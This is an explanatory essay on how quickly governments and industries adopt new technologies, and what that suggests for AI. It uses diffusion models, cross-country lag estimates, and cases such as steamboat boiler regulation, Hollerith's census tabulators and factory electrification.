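# How fast governments and critical industries adopt new technology, and what past delays suggest about AI

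## What adoption means and how delay is measured

Technology adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Critical industries, such as health care, finance, energy and transport, are those whose failure would endanger lives or basic services. Governments and critical industries have a mixed record on adoption, despite their reputation for being late. Some public bodies took decades to bring in machines that private firms already relied on, while others were among the first customers. The length and causes of these delays have practical importance now that artificial intelligence (AI) is entering ministries, hospitals and control rooms.

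The longest and most consequential delays concern general-purpose technologies. In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave that term its usual meaning of a technology that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and AI is the newest candidate. These features make delay hard to measure. Some waiting is sensible, because the technology keeps improving and late adopters get a better version. And if much of the benefit depends on further inventions, an organisation may buy the technology long before it gains anything from it.

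### Adoption, diffusion and intensity of use

An invention is no use to a tax office until someone there decides to use it. That decision is called adoption, and diffusion is the combined result of many such decisions. *Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Comin and Mestieri (2014), describes diffusion as the accumulation of a technology across adopters and over time.

Traditional statistics count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do, so they don't measure how much adopters use it. Comin and Mestieri give the example of payment cards. The number of card transactions per person is the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, but a survey of cardholders measures only the share. Intensity of use can matter more. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who studied cotton mills around 1910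 and attributed most of the productivity gap between countries to how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms. Asking whether a ministry "uses AI" has the same limitation.

Four delays follow from these distinctions:

- The *first-use lag* runs from a technology's invention to its first real use in a given country, sector or institution.
- The *spread time* is the time for use to rise from 10% to 90% of those who will eventually use the technology.
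- The *payoff lag* runs from first use to a measurable gain in productivity or service.
- The *understanding lag* is the time until public bodies know a technology well enough to buy, oversee or regulate it competently.

The payoff lag depends heavily on complementary investment, meaning the new buildings, data, skills, procedures and rules that a technology needs before it pays off. The electrification of factories is the classic case. The understanding lag is the hardest of the four delays to put a date on, because no single event marks when a government becomes competent. The first statute or specialist office can serve as a proxy, but legislators sometimes write rules for things they understand badly. The four delays do not have to come in order. A regulator may understand a technology years before or after its own ministry buys it.

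### The logistic curve

Spread time is the one delay with a standard piece of mathematics behind it. If you plot the share of potential users who have adopted a technology against time, the usual result is a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve:

share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted by year t, exp is the exponential function, and the midpoint m is the year in which half of eventual users have adopted. The speed of adoption depends on b. When there are few users, their number grows at a proportional rate of roughly b per year, and growth slows as fewer non-users remain.

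The share reaches 10% when exp(−b(t − m)) equals 9, which happens at t = m − ln(9)/b, where ln is the natural logarithm. It reaches 90% when the same expression equals 1/9, at t = m + ln(9)/b. The spread time is the gap between these two dates, 2 ln(9)/b = ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b.

In an invented example, a country has 1,000 hospitals, all of which will eventually buy a new kind of scanner. If b is 0.2 a year and the midpoint falls 30 years after the scanner's invention, the spread time is 4.4/0.2, or about 22 years. Ten hospitals have a scanner in year 7, 100 in year 19, 500 in year 30 and 900 in year 41. Adoption is fastest around the midpoint, when about 50 hospitals a year buy their first scanner. In year 7, when only 1% of hospitals have one, an observer might call the technology a failure even though it is spreading exactly on schedule.

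The same case shows a limit of the formula. The curve never reaches zero, so it implies that two or three hospitals had a scanner in the year it was invented. The curve therefore can't date first use, and the first-use lag has to be measured from separate evidence.

A second complication is that not everyone adopts in the end, so Comin and Mestieri add a parameter to the curve for the long-run level of use, or ceiling. If only 600 of the 1,000 hospitals ever buy a scanner, the spread time runs from the 60th purchase to the 540th. Nobody knows the ceiling while a technology is still spreading, so any spread time quoted then is partly a forecast.

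Curves of this kind fit simple counts of adopters well. Comin and Mestieri list cases including hybrid corn in American states, the antibiotic tetracycline among physicians in four US cities, and 22 manufacturing processes and machines in Britain. Economists disagree about why. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so news spreads slowly at first. In "probit" models, everyone may be well informed, but organisations adopt at different times because their costs and benefits differ. A good fit to the curve is compatible with either model. Other accounts stress a technology's growing legitimacy, or followers who copy a few pioneers. The choice between these explanations matters to anyone who wants to shorten a delay, because publicity helps an agency that has never heard of a machine but not one that has already found it too expensive.

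Adoption also stops following an S-curve when the measure includes how intensively a technology is used. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found this using data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. Later work with the same data, summarised by Comin and Mestieri, found that the logistic curve was a poor fit for 53% of the 3,921 technology-country pairs that could be tested. The most common reason was that the curve's ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars, personal computers and cash machines, because people who already had one went on to use more of them. Spread time is therefore a sound measure of how many organisations have adopted a technology, but it is a poor measure of how much they use it.

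*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) proposed a different measure for intensity of use, the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. The method would also work for institutions, with a benchmark such as a leading bank in place of the United States.

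### Estimates across countries

The most commonly quoted figure for the delay between invention and adoption is 45 years. It comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology arrived in each country from the shape of growth curves, because they had no record of the date for most of the 2,490 possible combinations of technology and country.

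Comin and Hobijn (2008) set out the full reasoning in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, an earlier version of the same paper. In their model, a technology is a family of production methods. Newer methods are more productive, and each method requires its own type of machine. To supply that machine in a country, a firm must pay a fixed cost up front. It does so only once the expected profits are large enough, so higher barriers mean a longer wait. Every extra method in use raises productivity, but the second adds far more than the fiftieth. Use of a technology should therefore climb steeply just after it arrives and flatten later. If one country's curve is still bending sharply while another's has straightened out, the first country probably started more recently.

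The equation they estimated is:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

On the left, m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, such as shipping tonnage or kilowatt-hours. On the right, y is the logarithm of national output and y − l is the logarithm of output per person. Together they account for richer countries' greater demand and higher wages. The constants μ and α come from other research, and ε is the error. β₁ captures a country's general level of use, and β₂ is a steady trend. T is the year of adoption. It appears only inside the logarithm that makes the curve bend, so it can be estimated from the bend. Comin and Hobijn estimated β₂ and β₃ from American data, applied them to every other country, and let β₁ and T differ by country. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

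The method dates the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788, and their adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. In the full sample, 1,278 combinations of technology and country had enough data, and 836 of those produced an estimate that was both plausible and reasonably precise. The average delay in this version was 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so few cases were close to the average. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%, which suggests that the delay depends more on the technology than on the country.

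The table shows some of Comin and Hobijn's 2008 estimates, in years. The American column combines each technology's average lag with the American lead over that average.

| Technology and assumed year of invention | Average lag, all countries | Lag, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships, 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telegraph, 1835 | 56 | 35 |
| Telephone, 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity, 1882 | 57 | 20 |
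| Cars, 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet, 1983 | 8 | 5 |

Comin and Hobijn's estimated lags locate a country's whole growth curve, and they are an unreliable guide to when anybody there first used a technology. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of electricity to 1882, when the first commercial power station opened on Pearl Street in New York, yet the estimated American lag is 20 years. They date passenger railways to 1825, when the first regular service began in England, yet the estimated British lag is 106 years. They acknowledge that the model often fits passenger railways badly. A few of the telephone estimates imply adoption seven years before the telephone existed. The exercise still has value, since errors of this kind partly cancel in an average of 836 estimates.

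Comin and Hobijn also found that delays have shrunk. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration began well before digital technology. They add that the trend can't continue forever. The average lag for the internet, which they date to 1983, was 8 years, so at the same rate the lag would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002.

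The data may also exaggerate the most recent gains. The series stop in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn kept only those with more than ten yearly observations. A country that took up the internet in 1998 could not enter the sample, so the longest lag the method could detect was about ten years for the internet and about twenty for mobile phones and personal computers. The longest lags they report for these three technologies almost exactly match those limits. Some of the decline is surely real, because American lags, which the cut-off hardly affects, were also shorter for computers than for ships or electricity. But the American lags fall much less regularly than the average, and the telephone does not fit a pattern of steady acceleration.

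### Faster arrival, uneven use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag fell by about 0.8% in a group of 17 "Western" countries, which includes Japan, and by about 1.1% in the rest of the world, so poorer countries have been catching up in how soon technologies reach them. The Western rate applies to most of the governments whose records historians know best, and it is modest, since lags falling at that rate take about ninety years to halve.

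The gap in intensity of use, however, was wider for newer inventions than for older ones. Non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted about 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Comin and Mestieri calculate that slow adoption explains much of the divergence in incomes between the two groups in the nineteenth century, and that less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. The finding concerns countries, but the same reasoning could apply to a government department that buys a system early and is slow to use it.

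The newest estimates come from economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Developing economies used technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, but for mobile networks the gap had closed or reversed. The headline finding of WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) is that technologies now spread at unprecedented speed while gaps in use narrow.

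The measured speed of adoption depends a good deal on the chosen start date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after engineers had finished the hardest work, but they date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Their data on electric cars begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the average lag they report is also 37 years. If they had counted from the first mass-market model, electric cars would appear to be one of the fastest technologies on their list. Measuring AI adoption involves the same choice, since the invention of AI could plausibly be dated anywhere from the 1950s to the 2020s.

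The finding that gaps in use have narrowed is open to a different objection. The case for convergence after 1990 rests only on the three mobile networks, which Fink and colleagues measure by the number of people who live within reach of a signal. This measures availability and is a poor guide to how much people use the networks. For the internet and personal computers, where the data count users and machines, they estimate that developing economies still lag far behind.

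### What national averages leave out

All of these estimates describe countries. A national total for telephones or kilowatt-hours covers households, shops, factories and the state, so it can't show which institutions adopted first. Two countries might have the same lag even if government adopted early in one and lagged behind private firms in the other. Measuring an institution's first-use lag requires dated records of events such as signing a contract, sending a first message or switching on a machine.

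The averages also include many countries far from the technological frontier. In the 2008 figures from Comin and Hobijn, sub-Saharan countries adopted the telegraph about 30 years later than the average country, and the United States adopted it about 20 years earlier. The worldwide average of 45 years is too long to use as the normal delay for the United States or Britain, which nearly always adopted faster than that.

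Comin and Mestieri selected major technologies with data for both rich and poor countries, and they state that they assume these to be representative of all inventions of the period. Fink and colleagues selected theirs in much the same way, so both samples leave out technologies that never spread. In a sample made up entirely of successes, early adopters look good and every year of waiting looks like a loss. But an official in 1840 or 1960 could not know which machines would succeed. A ministry that declined one that later disappeared saved money, and these data don't include such decisions.

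Finally, these studies measure the arrival and use of technology. They do not estimate how long any organisation waited for service to improve after adopting a technology (the payoff lag), or when its regulators came to understand it (the understanding lag). Evidence on both lags comes from histories of particular institutions. These are fewer and less uniform than the national series, but they record who bought what, when, and what went wrong.

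## Steamboats, telegraphs, typewriters and punched cards in government, 1807–1914

The United States government took 45 years to regulate steamboat boilers effectively, yet it ran a national census on punched-card machines about six years after their inventor began patenting them. The British Civil Service was slow to take on typists, while the British-run government of India employed far more typists than private firms there did. Both governments were quick in some cases and slow in others, so explanations for delay have to come from the details of each case.

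### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807. Nine years later the boiler of the *Washington* blew up near Marietta, Ohio, in the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat. In 1817 Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel to study the danger. The panel could not say why boilers exploded, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, but it recommended two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and a strength test like the one for gun barrels. The council passed the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Thirty-five years later, federal law required a locked valve and a strength test.

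Congress was unsure of its power to regulate navigation between states until the Supreme Court confirmed it in *Gibbons v. Ogden* in 1824. In the same year the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, and the House of Representatives considered a bill to outlaw high-pressure boilers, which failed. Members had almost no information about steam engines, and the bill may have targeted the wrong type of boiler. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an 1832 congressional report that found lower-pressure boilers had injured more people.

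In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, but boat owners told his two investigators that boilers were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was studying explosions. He offered to pay for experiments, which cost about $1,500. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

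A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache studied boiler explosions from 1831 to 1836. They built a small glass boiler to watch the water inside and blew up other boilers in a quarry. They found that the water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to a popular theory that boilers burst because the hydrogen exploded. They also burst a boiler by raising the pressure gradually, which rivermen had thought impossible without a sudden jump in pressure. Adding water lowered the pressure in the experiments, and adding more lowered it further, although engineers had blamed explosions on cold water flashing into high-pressure steam when it entered an overheated boiler.

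The Institute's reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837 proposed inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Officials now knew roughly what to do, but Congress still did not act. Daniel Webster quoted one member's view: "Let the Government attend to its own business". The Senate passed a bill in January 1838 at President Van Buren's urging. The House agreed only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed at least 120 people.

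The Act of 1838 was weak. It ordered an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard, on the master's word, and that the law provided no punishment for this. The committee wanted a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. It also said that France already had an efficient code in force.

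Yet the committee's explanation of explosions was very close to the flash-steam theory that the Institute had disproved four years earlier. Few people on the rivers knew of the Institute's report, which had a print run of only 500 apart from its appearance in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long abstracts of it in an edition of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that popular understanding began to improve that year.

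The Act of 1852 set up the Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors tested every passenger boat's boilers each year at one and a half times working pressure and licensed engineers and pilots. Western boat owners supported the reform, partly because the government would now pay for inspections. This also meant that inspectors no longer lived on fees from the people they inspected.

"Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", a 1966 article by the historian John Burke, presented all this as the failure of an unregulated industry, which forced a reluctant government to act. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the industry failed. On the western rivers, where most explosions happened, they found about 44 explosions per billion person-miles (miles travelled by passengers and crew) in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2 in 1853–60. Most of the improvement therefore came before effective regulation,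 as builders made better pumps, gauges and boiler plates.

Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from the 1838 Act, but they did detect one from the 1852 Act. The explosion rate was more than three-quarters below the earlier trend in 1853 and about two-fifths below it in 1860. The gap narrowed because the trend itself was falling. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there are only eight years of data and a pump that kept boilers filled while a boat was docked had spread shortly before the Act. The timing does fit the law, because the effect was not statistically significant when they assumed a break in 1848 or 1850 instead.

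The new regulators also made mistakes. Even after twenty years of research on boilers, they did not know which safety devices would work on a moving boat. In the mid-1850s the Treasury Department put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of steamboats (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). The guard used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer of an overheated boiler. It apparently worked poorly. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control over their own machinery, and by the early 1860s their revolt had ended its use.

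### The telegraph in foreign ministries

A foreign ministry could not adopt the telegraph on its own. A telegraph office in London was of little use to an envoy until someone had run a line to his part of the world, so each embassy had its own first-use lag.

Japan was among the most remote British postings. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* describes the first British ministers there as almost completely independent, because London knew little about the country and instructions took two to three months to arrive. By 1871 an unbroken telegraph line ran from London to Nagasaki, 36 years after the telegraph's invention, which Comin and Hobijn date to 1835. The Foreign Office could have done little to shorten this delay, because most of it was the time it took to build a network across Asia.

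The obvious prediction is that fast instructions turned ambassadors into messengers. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, examined the question through three crises:

- the War of 1812, before the telegraph existed;
- the *Trent* affair of 1861, when the US Navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship and no working cable yet crossed the Atlantic;
- the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico.

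According to a review in Publishers Weekly, Nickles concluded that the telegraph did not always take away envoys' autonomy. The Japanese case suggests that one reason was that a ministry that knew little about a country still needed its envoy's judgement, however quickly it could send him orders.

The telegraph changed the daily work more predictably. Steury (2004) notes in another review of *Under the Wire* that Victorian diplomats were unused to sustained labour, and they were unready for the faster pace. Somebody had to encode and encipher each message as well as write it. The complementary investment was mostly in codes and people to use them.

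### Typewriters and filing

Remington began making typewriters on a large scale in 1873, but they were not widely used in Britain until the 1880s, according to *Typewriters and Typists* (Wånggren, 2017). Government offices were therefore not far behind other users at first. *Once Upon a Time*, a 1941 magazine article, gives the number of typists in British government service as six in 1890, 600 in 1914 and 10,000 in 1941. By 1892, seven departments employed women typists.

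A government can adopt a technology long before it uses it heavily. Several departments had typists within 20 years of the first Remingtons, yet in 1914 the government employed only 6% as many typists as it would in 1941. The count for 1890 may cover women only. The historian Zimmeck describes Post Office boys who typed before women took over the work, so the machines may have arrived earlier than the count indicates.

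Zimmeck calls the typewriter's introduction into the Civil Service a "protracted, fragmentary and discontinuous process". Much of the trouble concerned the status of typists. In July 1890 the MP Charles Bradlaugh asked which departments would employ "female type-writers", who would appoint them, what they would earn and whether departments had to use a particular machine. The reply in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, first cited a royal commission that had favoured employing women. The typists petitioned for better pay and permanent posts. Hansard records that in November 1893 the Treasury told the Commons it proposed to give them both, but had not finished the details. By Zimmeck's account, the Treasury kept trying to undermine their position, and the Post Office created an inferior grade for them.

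The typewriter changed the flow of paper very little. Civil servants had written documents by hand, and clerks had copied them by hand for the files. After the typewriter arrived, civil servants still wrote by hand, but typists made the copies (Moss and Thomas, 2022, *The Motives for and Consequences of the Introduction of Typewriters*). The filing system survived until officials began typing and emailing their own documents, when it seems to have broken down. A department could therefore take on typists without reorganising anything else, which made the typewriter easy to adopt but limited its benefits.

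In *The Government Machine*, Agar attributes the mechanisation of British government to "expert movements", groups whose authority came from their expertise and who used machines to gain control over the work of the state. If Agar is right, how quickly a department mechanised depended partly on whether it had such a group. Explanations based on the habits of British officials can be tested against India, where government employed many more typists than the private sector until at least the 1920s, according to The Wire.

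The US Congress dealt with growing paperwork mainly by authorising departments to throw some of it away. After a fire at the Interior Department in 1877, members discussed building a fireproof hall of records (Dorman 2008, *The Creation and Destruction of the 1890 Federal Census*), but in February 1889 they chose a cheaper option, a procedure for disposing of "useless papers". Record-keeping was so poor that officials designing the 1890 census forms had to work from scrapbooks of the 1880 forms that a far-sighted employee had taken home.

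### Punched cards and the 1890 census

The same census office would soon be one of the most mechanised in the world. Its trouble with counting began in 1850, when Congress moved the work from local marshals to Washington. Clerks there made tally marks on large sheets and had to go through the forms again for each new table. Ruggles and Magnuson report in *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020* that the staff grew from 170 for the 1850 census to 1,495 for 1880. Even so, the 1880 tabulation took almost a decade, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the 1890 Decennial Census*.

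The engineer Herman Hollerith complained in *An Electric Tabulating System* in April 1889 that the census office had never compiled the 1880 answers on whether people were married, probably for lack of funds. Demand for detail was also rising. The office had sorted the population into 14 age groups in 1860 and into more than 100 in 1880.

Hollerith had worked on the 1880 census, and his remedy was to record each person on a card. A clerk punched holes in the card, and the position of each hole stood for a fact such as "female" or "born abroad". An operator then pressed a set of sprung pins onto the card. Where there was a hole, a pin passed through into a cup of mercury and completed an electric circuit, which advanced a counter by one. The machine could count combinations of facts and sort the cards for the next table at the same time.

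The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* date Hollerith's first patent on the punched-card system to 1884. Other public bodies used it before the Census Office did. By 1889 the US Army's Surgeon-General was using the cards for 40,000 to 50,000 health records a year, and Hollerith had also tabulated deaths in Baltimore, New York and New Jersey. Officials could therefore see the method working on a small scale before they relied on it for a census.

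Census officials also held a competition. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* dates it to 1888, but Ruggles and Magnuson say 1889, which fits better because the superintendent who ordered it took office that April. Three contestants processed the 1880 returns of 10,491 people in St Louis. Charles Pidgin used coloured cardboard chips and William Hunt used paper slips. Hollerith transcribed the returns in 72.5 hours, while the others took 100.5 and 144.5. He then tabulated them in 5.5 hours, while the others took 44.5 and 55.5.

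Hollerith's machine tabulated at least eight times as fast as its rivals, but it cut the total time by only about half, to 78 hours, because punching the cards took 93% of that time. The advantage grew with every further table. If each extra set of tables had taken as long as the first, Hollerith would have needed about 128 hours for ten sets. A rival that matched the faster of the other two times at each stage would have needed about 546. Electric tabulation therefore suited a census, which required hundreds of tables from the same records, much better than an office that needed a single total.

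Estimates of how much time the machines saved in the 1890 census range from six weeks to three years, according to WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024). The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* states that the full results came out 18 months sooner than those of 1880, although the office had collected more data. The last of the work continued until July 1897.

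Hollerith's machines saved the Census Office a modest amount of money. Ruggles and Magnuson report the office's estimate that it saved $580,000 in wages, out of which it paid Hollerith $230,390 to rent 56 machines for four years. WETA's figure of a $5 million cut in processing costs can't be a fall from 1880, when the entire census cost $5.8 million and the Washington office accounted for $2.4 million of that. The office employed about 3,000 clerks for the 1890 census, which Dorman points out was the most expensive up to that time. That census asked more questions and published more results than any before it, so much of the benefit came as extra statistics.

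Dorman argues that confidence in the cards also encouraged officials to keep only one copy of the original forms. The superintendent, Robert Porter, said that once clerks had punched the cards correctly, the forms were "put away forever". But the cards carried no names, and a fire in 1921 destroyed most of the forms.

Porter had strong reasons to move early. His office had one enormous, repetitive task that it could not postpone, and everyone could see that the old method was failing. Renting the machines spared it the cost of buying them. It was also a temporary body that had not existed before 17 April 1889, so it had few permanent clerks with jobs to protect. Census offices had faced much the same task since 1850, however, and had used tally marks for four censuses before a former employee offered something better.

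This success left the census office dependent on a single supplier. The office rented 311 tabulators from Hollerith for the 1900 census, and a later director thought the fees exorbitant. The bureau, by then permanent, opened its own machine shop in 1907 and processed most of the 1910 census on equipment it had designed itself. It continued to adopt new machines and installed its first electronic computer in 1951.

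### Dates and delays

| Case | Starting point | First government use or rule | Delay | Later landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US Congress | Commercial service, 1807 | Weak Act, 1838 | 31 years | Effective Act, 1852 (45 years) |
| Telegraph, British envoys in Japan | Invention, 1835 | Line from London to Nagasaki, 1871 | 36 years | None |
| Typewriters, British Civil Service | Large-scale manufacture, 1873 | Six typists in post, 1890 | 17 years at most | 600 typists, 1914 (41 years) |
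| Punched cards, US census | First patent, 1884 | Census of 1890 | 6 years | Bureau's own machines, 1910 (26 years) |

The delays in the table are not strictly comparable. The boiler figures measure how long Congress took to understand and regulate a technology that other people owned, while the rest measure how long governments took to use a technology themselves. The starting points also differ. If the typewriter delay were counted from the writing machines of the eighteenth century, the Civil Service would look far slower.

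Even so, the census differed from the slower cases in ways that probably mattered. Officials could safely time the machines on old records, whereas Congress had no such test for a boiler law and learned mainly from disasters. A slow count hurt the Census Office, but boiler explosions hurt passengers and crew, who could not vote on the law. Porter could also rent machines on his own authority, while the Foreign Office had to wait for cables to be laid and the steamboat reformers had to win over both houses of Congress. And the new machines threatened few people in his office, unlike the typewriter, which set off years of argument over grades and pay. We cannot tell from four cases which of these differences mattered most, because the Census Office had all the advantages at once.

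## Electricity in factories, farms and public services, 1880–1950

Punched cards proved useful in the first American census that used them, but electric motors took about forty years to bring similar benefits to American manufacturing, even though some factories bought them almost as soon as they could. Much of that delay arose because motors made little difference until owners rebuilt their factories around them. Governments used electricity too, but they had more influence by deciding who could sell it, at what price, and eventually whether it reached farms.

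The economic historian Paul David wrote the best-known account of the delay to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that electric dynamos, or generators, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". A short version followed in 1990, and forecasters now often apply the argument to AI.

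Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in the early 1880s. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, electric motors made up less than 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of American factories at the end of that decade. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and passed half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged only then. David's explanation is that manufacturers keep an old production method as long as its buildings and machines are worth keeping, and that a new method is not much better until people have learned to design for it.

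The logistic curve fits the rise in motors well. A rise from 5% to 50% in 20 years gives b = ln(19)/20, or about 0.147 a year. If the ceiling is 100%, the spread time is 4.4/0.147, or about 30 years. The table compares this curve, which has its midpoint in 1919, to figures from David and from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history of power in American factories.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Logistic curve |
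|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 1% |
| 1899 | just under 5% | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% | 10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% | 81% |

These figures measure horsepower regardless of how the motors were used, so they include the full horsepower of motors that only turned the old steam-age machinery.

### From line shafts to individual motors

Before electricity, a factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use. According to estimates Devine collected,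 turning the shafting took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

Most early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and left everything else unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement, next to the old engines, drove 1,700 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

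In the 1890s some engineers began to divide up the shafting, an arrangement called group drive. Each motor turned a short shaft that served one group of machines, so a department could start or stop by itself. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting in all. Managers could group related machines in specialised shops, and architects could add wings that would have been hard to reach with belts from a central engine.

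Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. Overhead cranes could run anywhere because no belts were in the way. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, which made buildings lighter and cheaper. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the new factories were more likely to have a single storey, with machines in a line, and that managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

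The US Government Printing Office was an early user of electric motors. By 1901 it had fitted in forty more presses without adding floor space, at a time when motors supplied less than a tenth of American factory power. But printers in general electrified quickly because they needed clean rooms and steady speeds, and in 1889 they owned more than a quarter of all factory motor capacity. The Printing Office was therefore early compared with manufacturers as a whole, but probably not compared with other printers.

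### Why owners kept their steam engines

Cheaper fuel was a weak reason to switch to electricity. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, Devine reports, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost even in the best case. Wengenroth (1993) argues in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* that where steam was already established, electric drives had a chance only if they could do something that steam could not easily do.

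Factories gained more from the extra output that electric drive allowed than from the coal it saved. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many said they had raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were their own estimates, and Crocker was an enthusiast, so the figures may be too high. But even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

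To get the full gain from electricity, an owner had to redesign the factory, which was rarely worth the money while the old one still worked. Suppose a mill owner could save $10,000 a year by moving to an electric factory that costs $150,000. At 8%, interest alone would be $12,000 a year, so the owner keeps the old factory. Its engine, shafts and building may be worse, but they are already paid for. A firm that needs a new factory anyway compares the price of an electric one with that of a steam-driven one, and may well choose electricity. Electric drive therefore spread most easily through new construction, and David and Wright argue that high investment in the 1920s gave many firms the opportunity to adopt it.

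Unit drive also needed more total motor capacity than group drive, often five to seven times as much. A shared motor could be sized for the average load of its group because the machines rarely all ran at full power together, but with unit drive each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load.

Toolmakers and power companies also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers offered 30% of their range in versions for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and generated the rest. By 1919 the share they bought had risen to 57%, after steam turbines and larger networks had cut the utilities' costs. Some utilities also supplied expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge.

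Older methods of driving machinery lasted a long time. A General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its line shafts until 1962.

### The surge of the 1920s

Economists measure such gains with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Such a broad change suggests a common cause more than separate inventions. The amount of capital per unit of output also fell in 15 of 17 industry groups in the 1920s, after rising in all of them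 between 1899 and 1909. Lighter buildings, less shafting and a faster flow of materials would have had that effect.

David compared industries to find the cause of the productivity surge of 1919–29. He distinguished motors that replaced a steam engine from "secondary" motors, which drove tools, machines and hoists on the factory floor. He reports that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of secondary motors. The link may not be entirely causal, because industries that bought many small motors may also have had newer buildings or better managers. Secondary motors are also only a proxy for unit drive, since nobody collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed their power.

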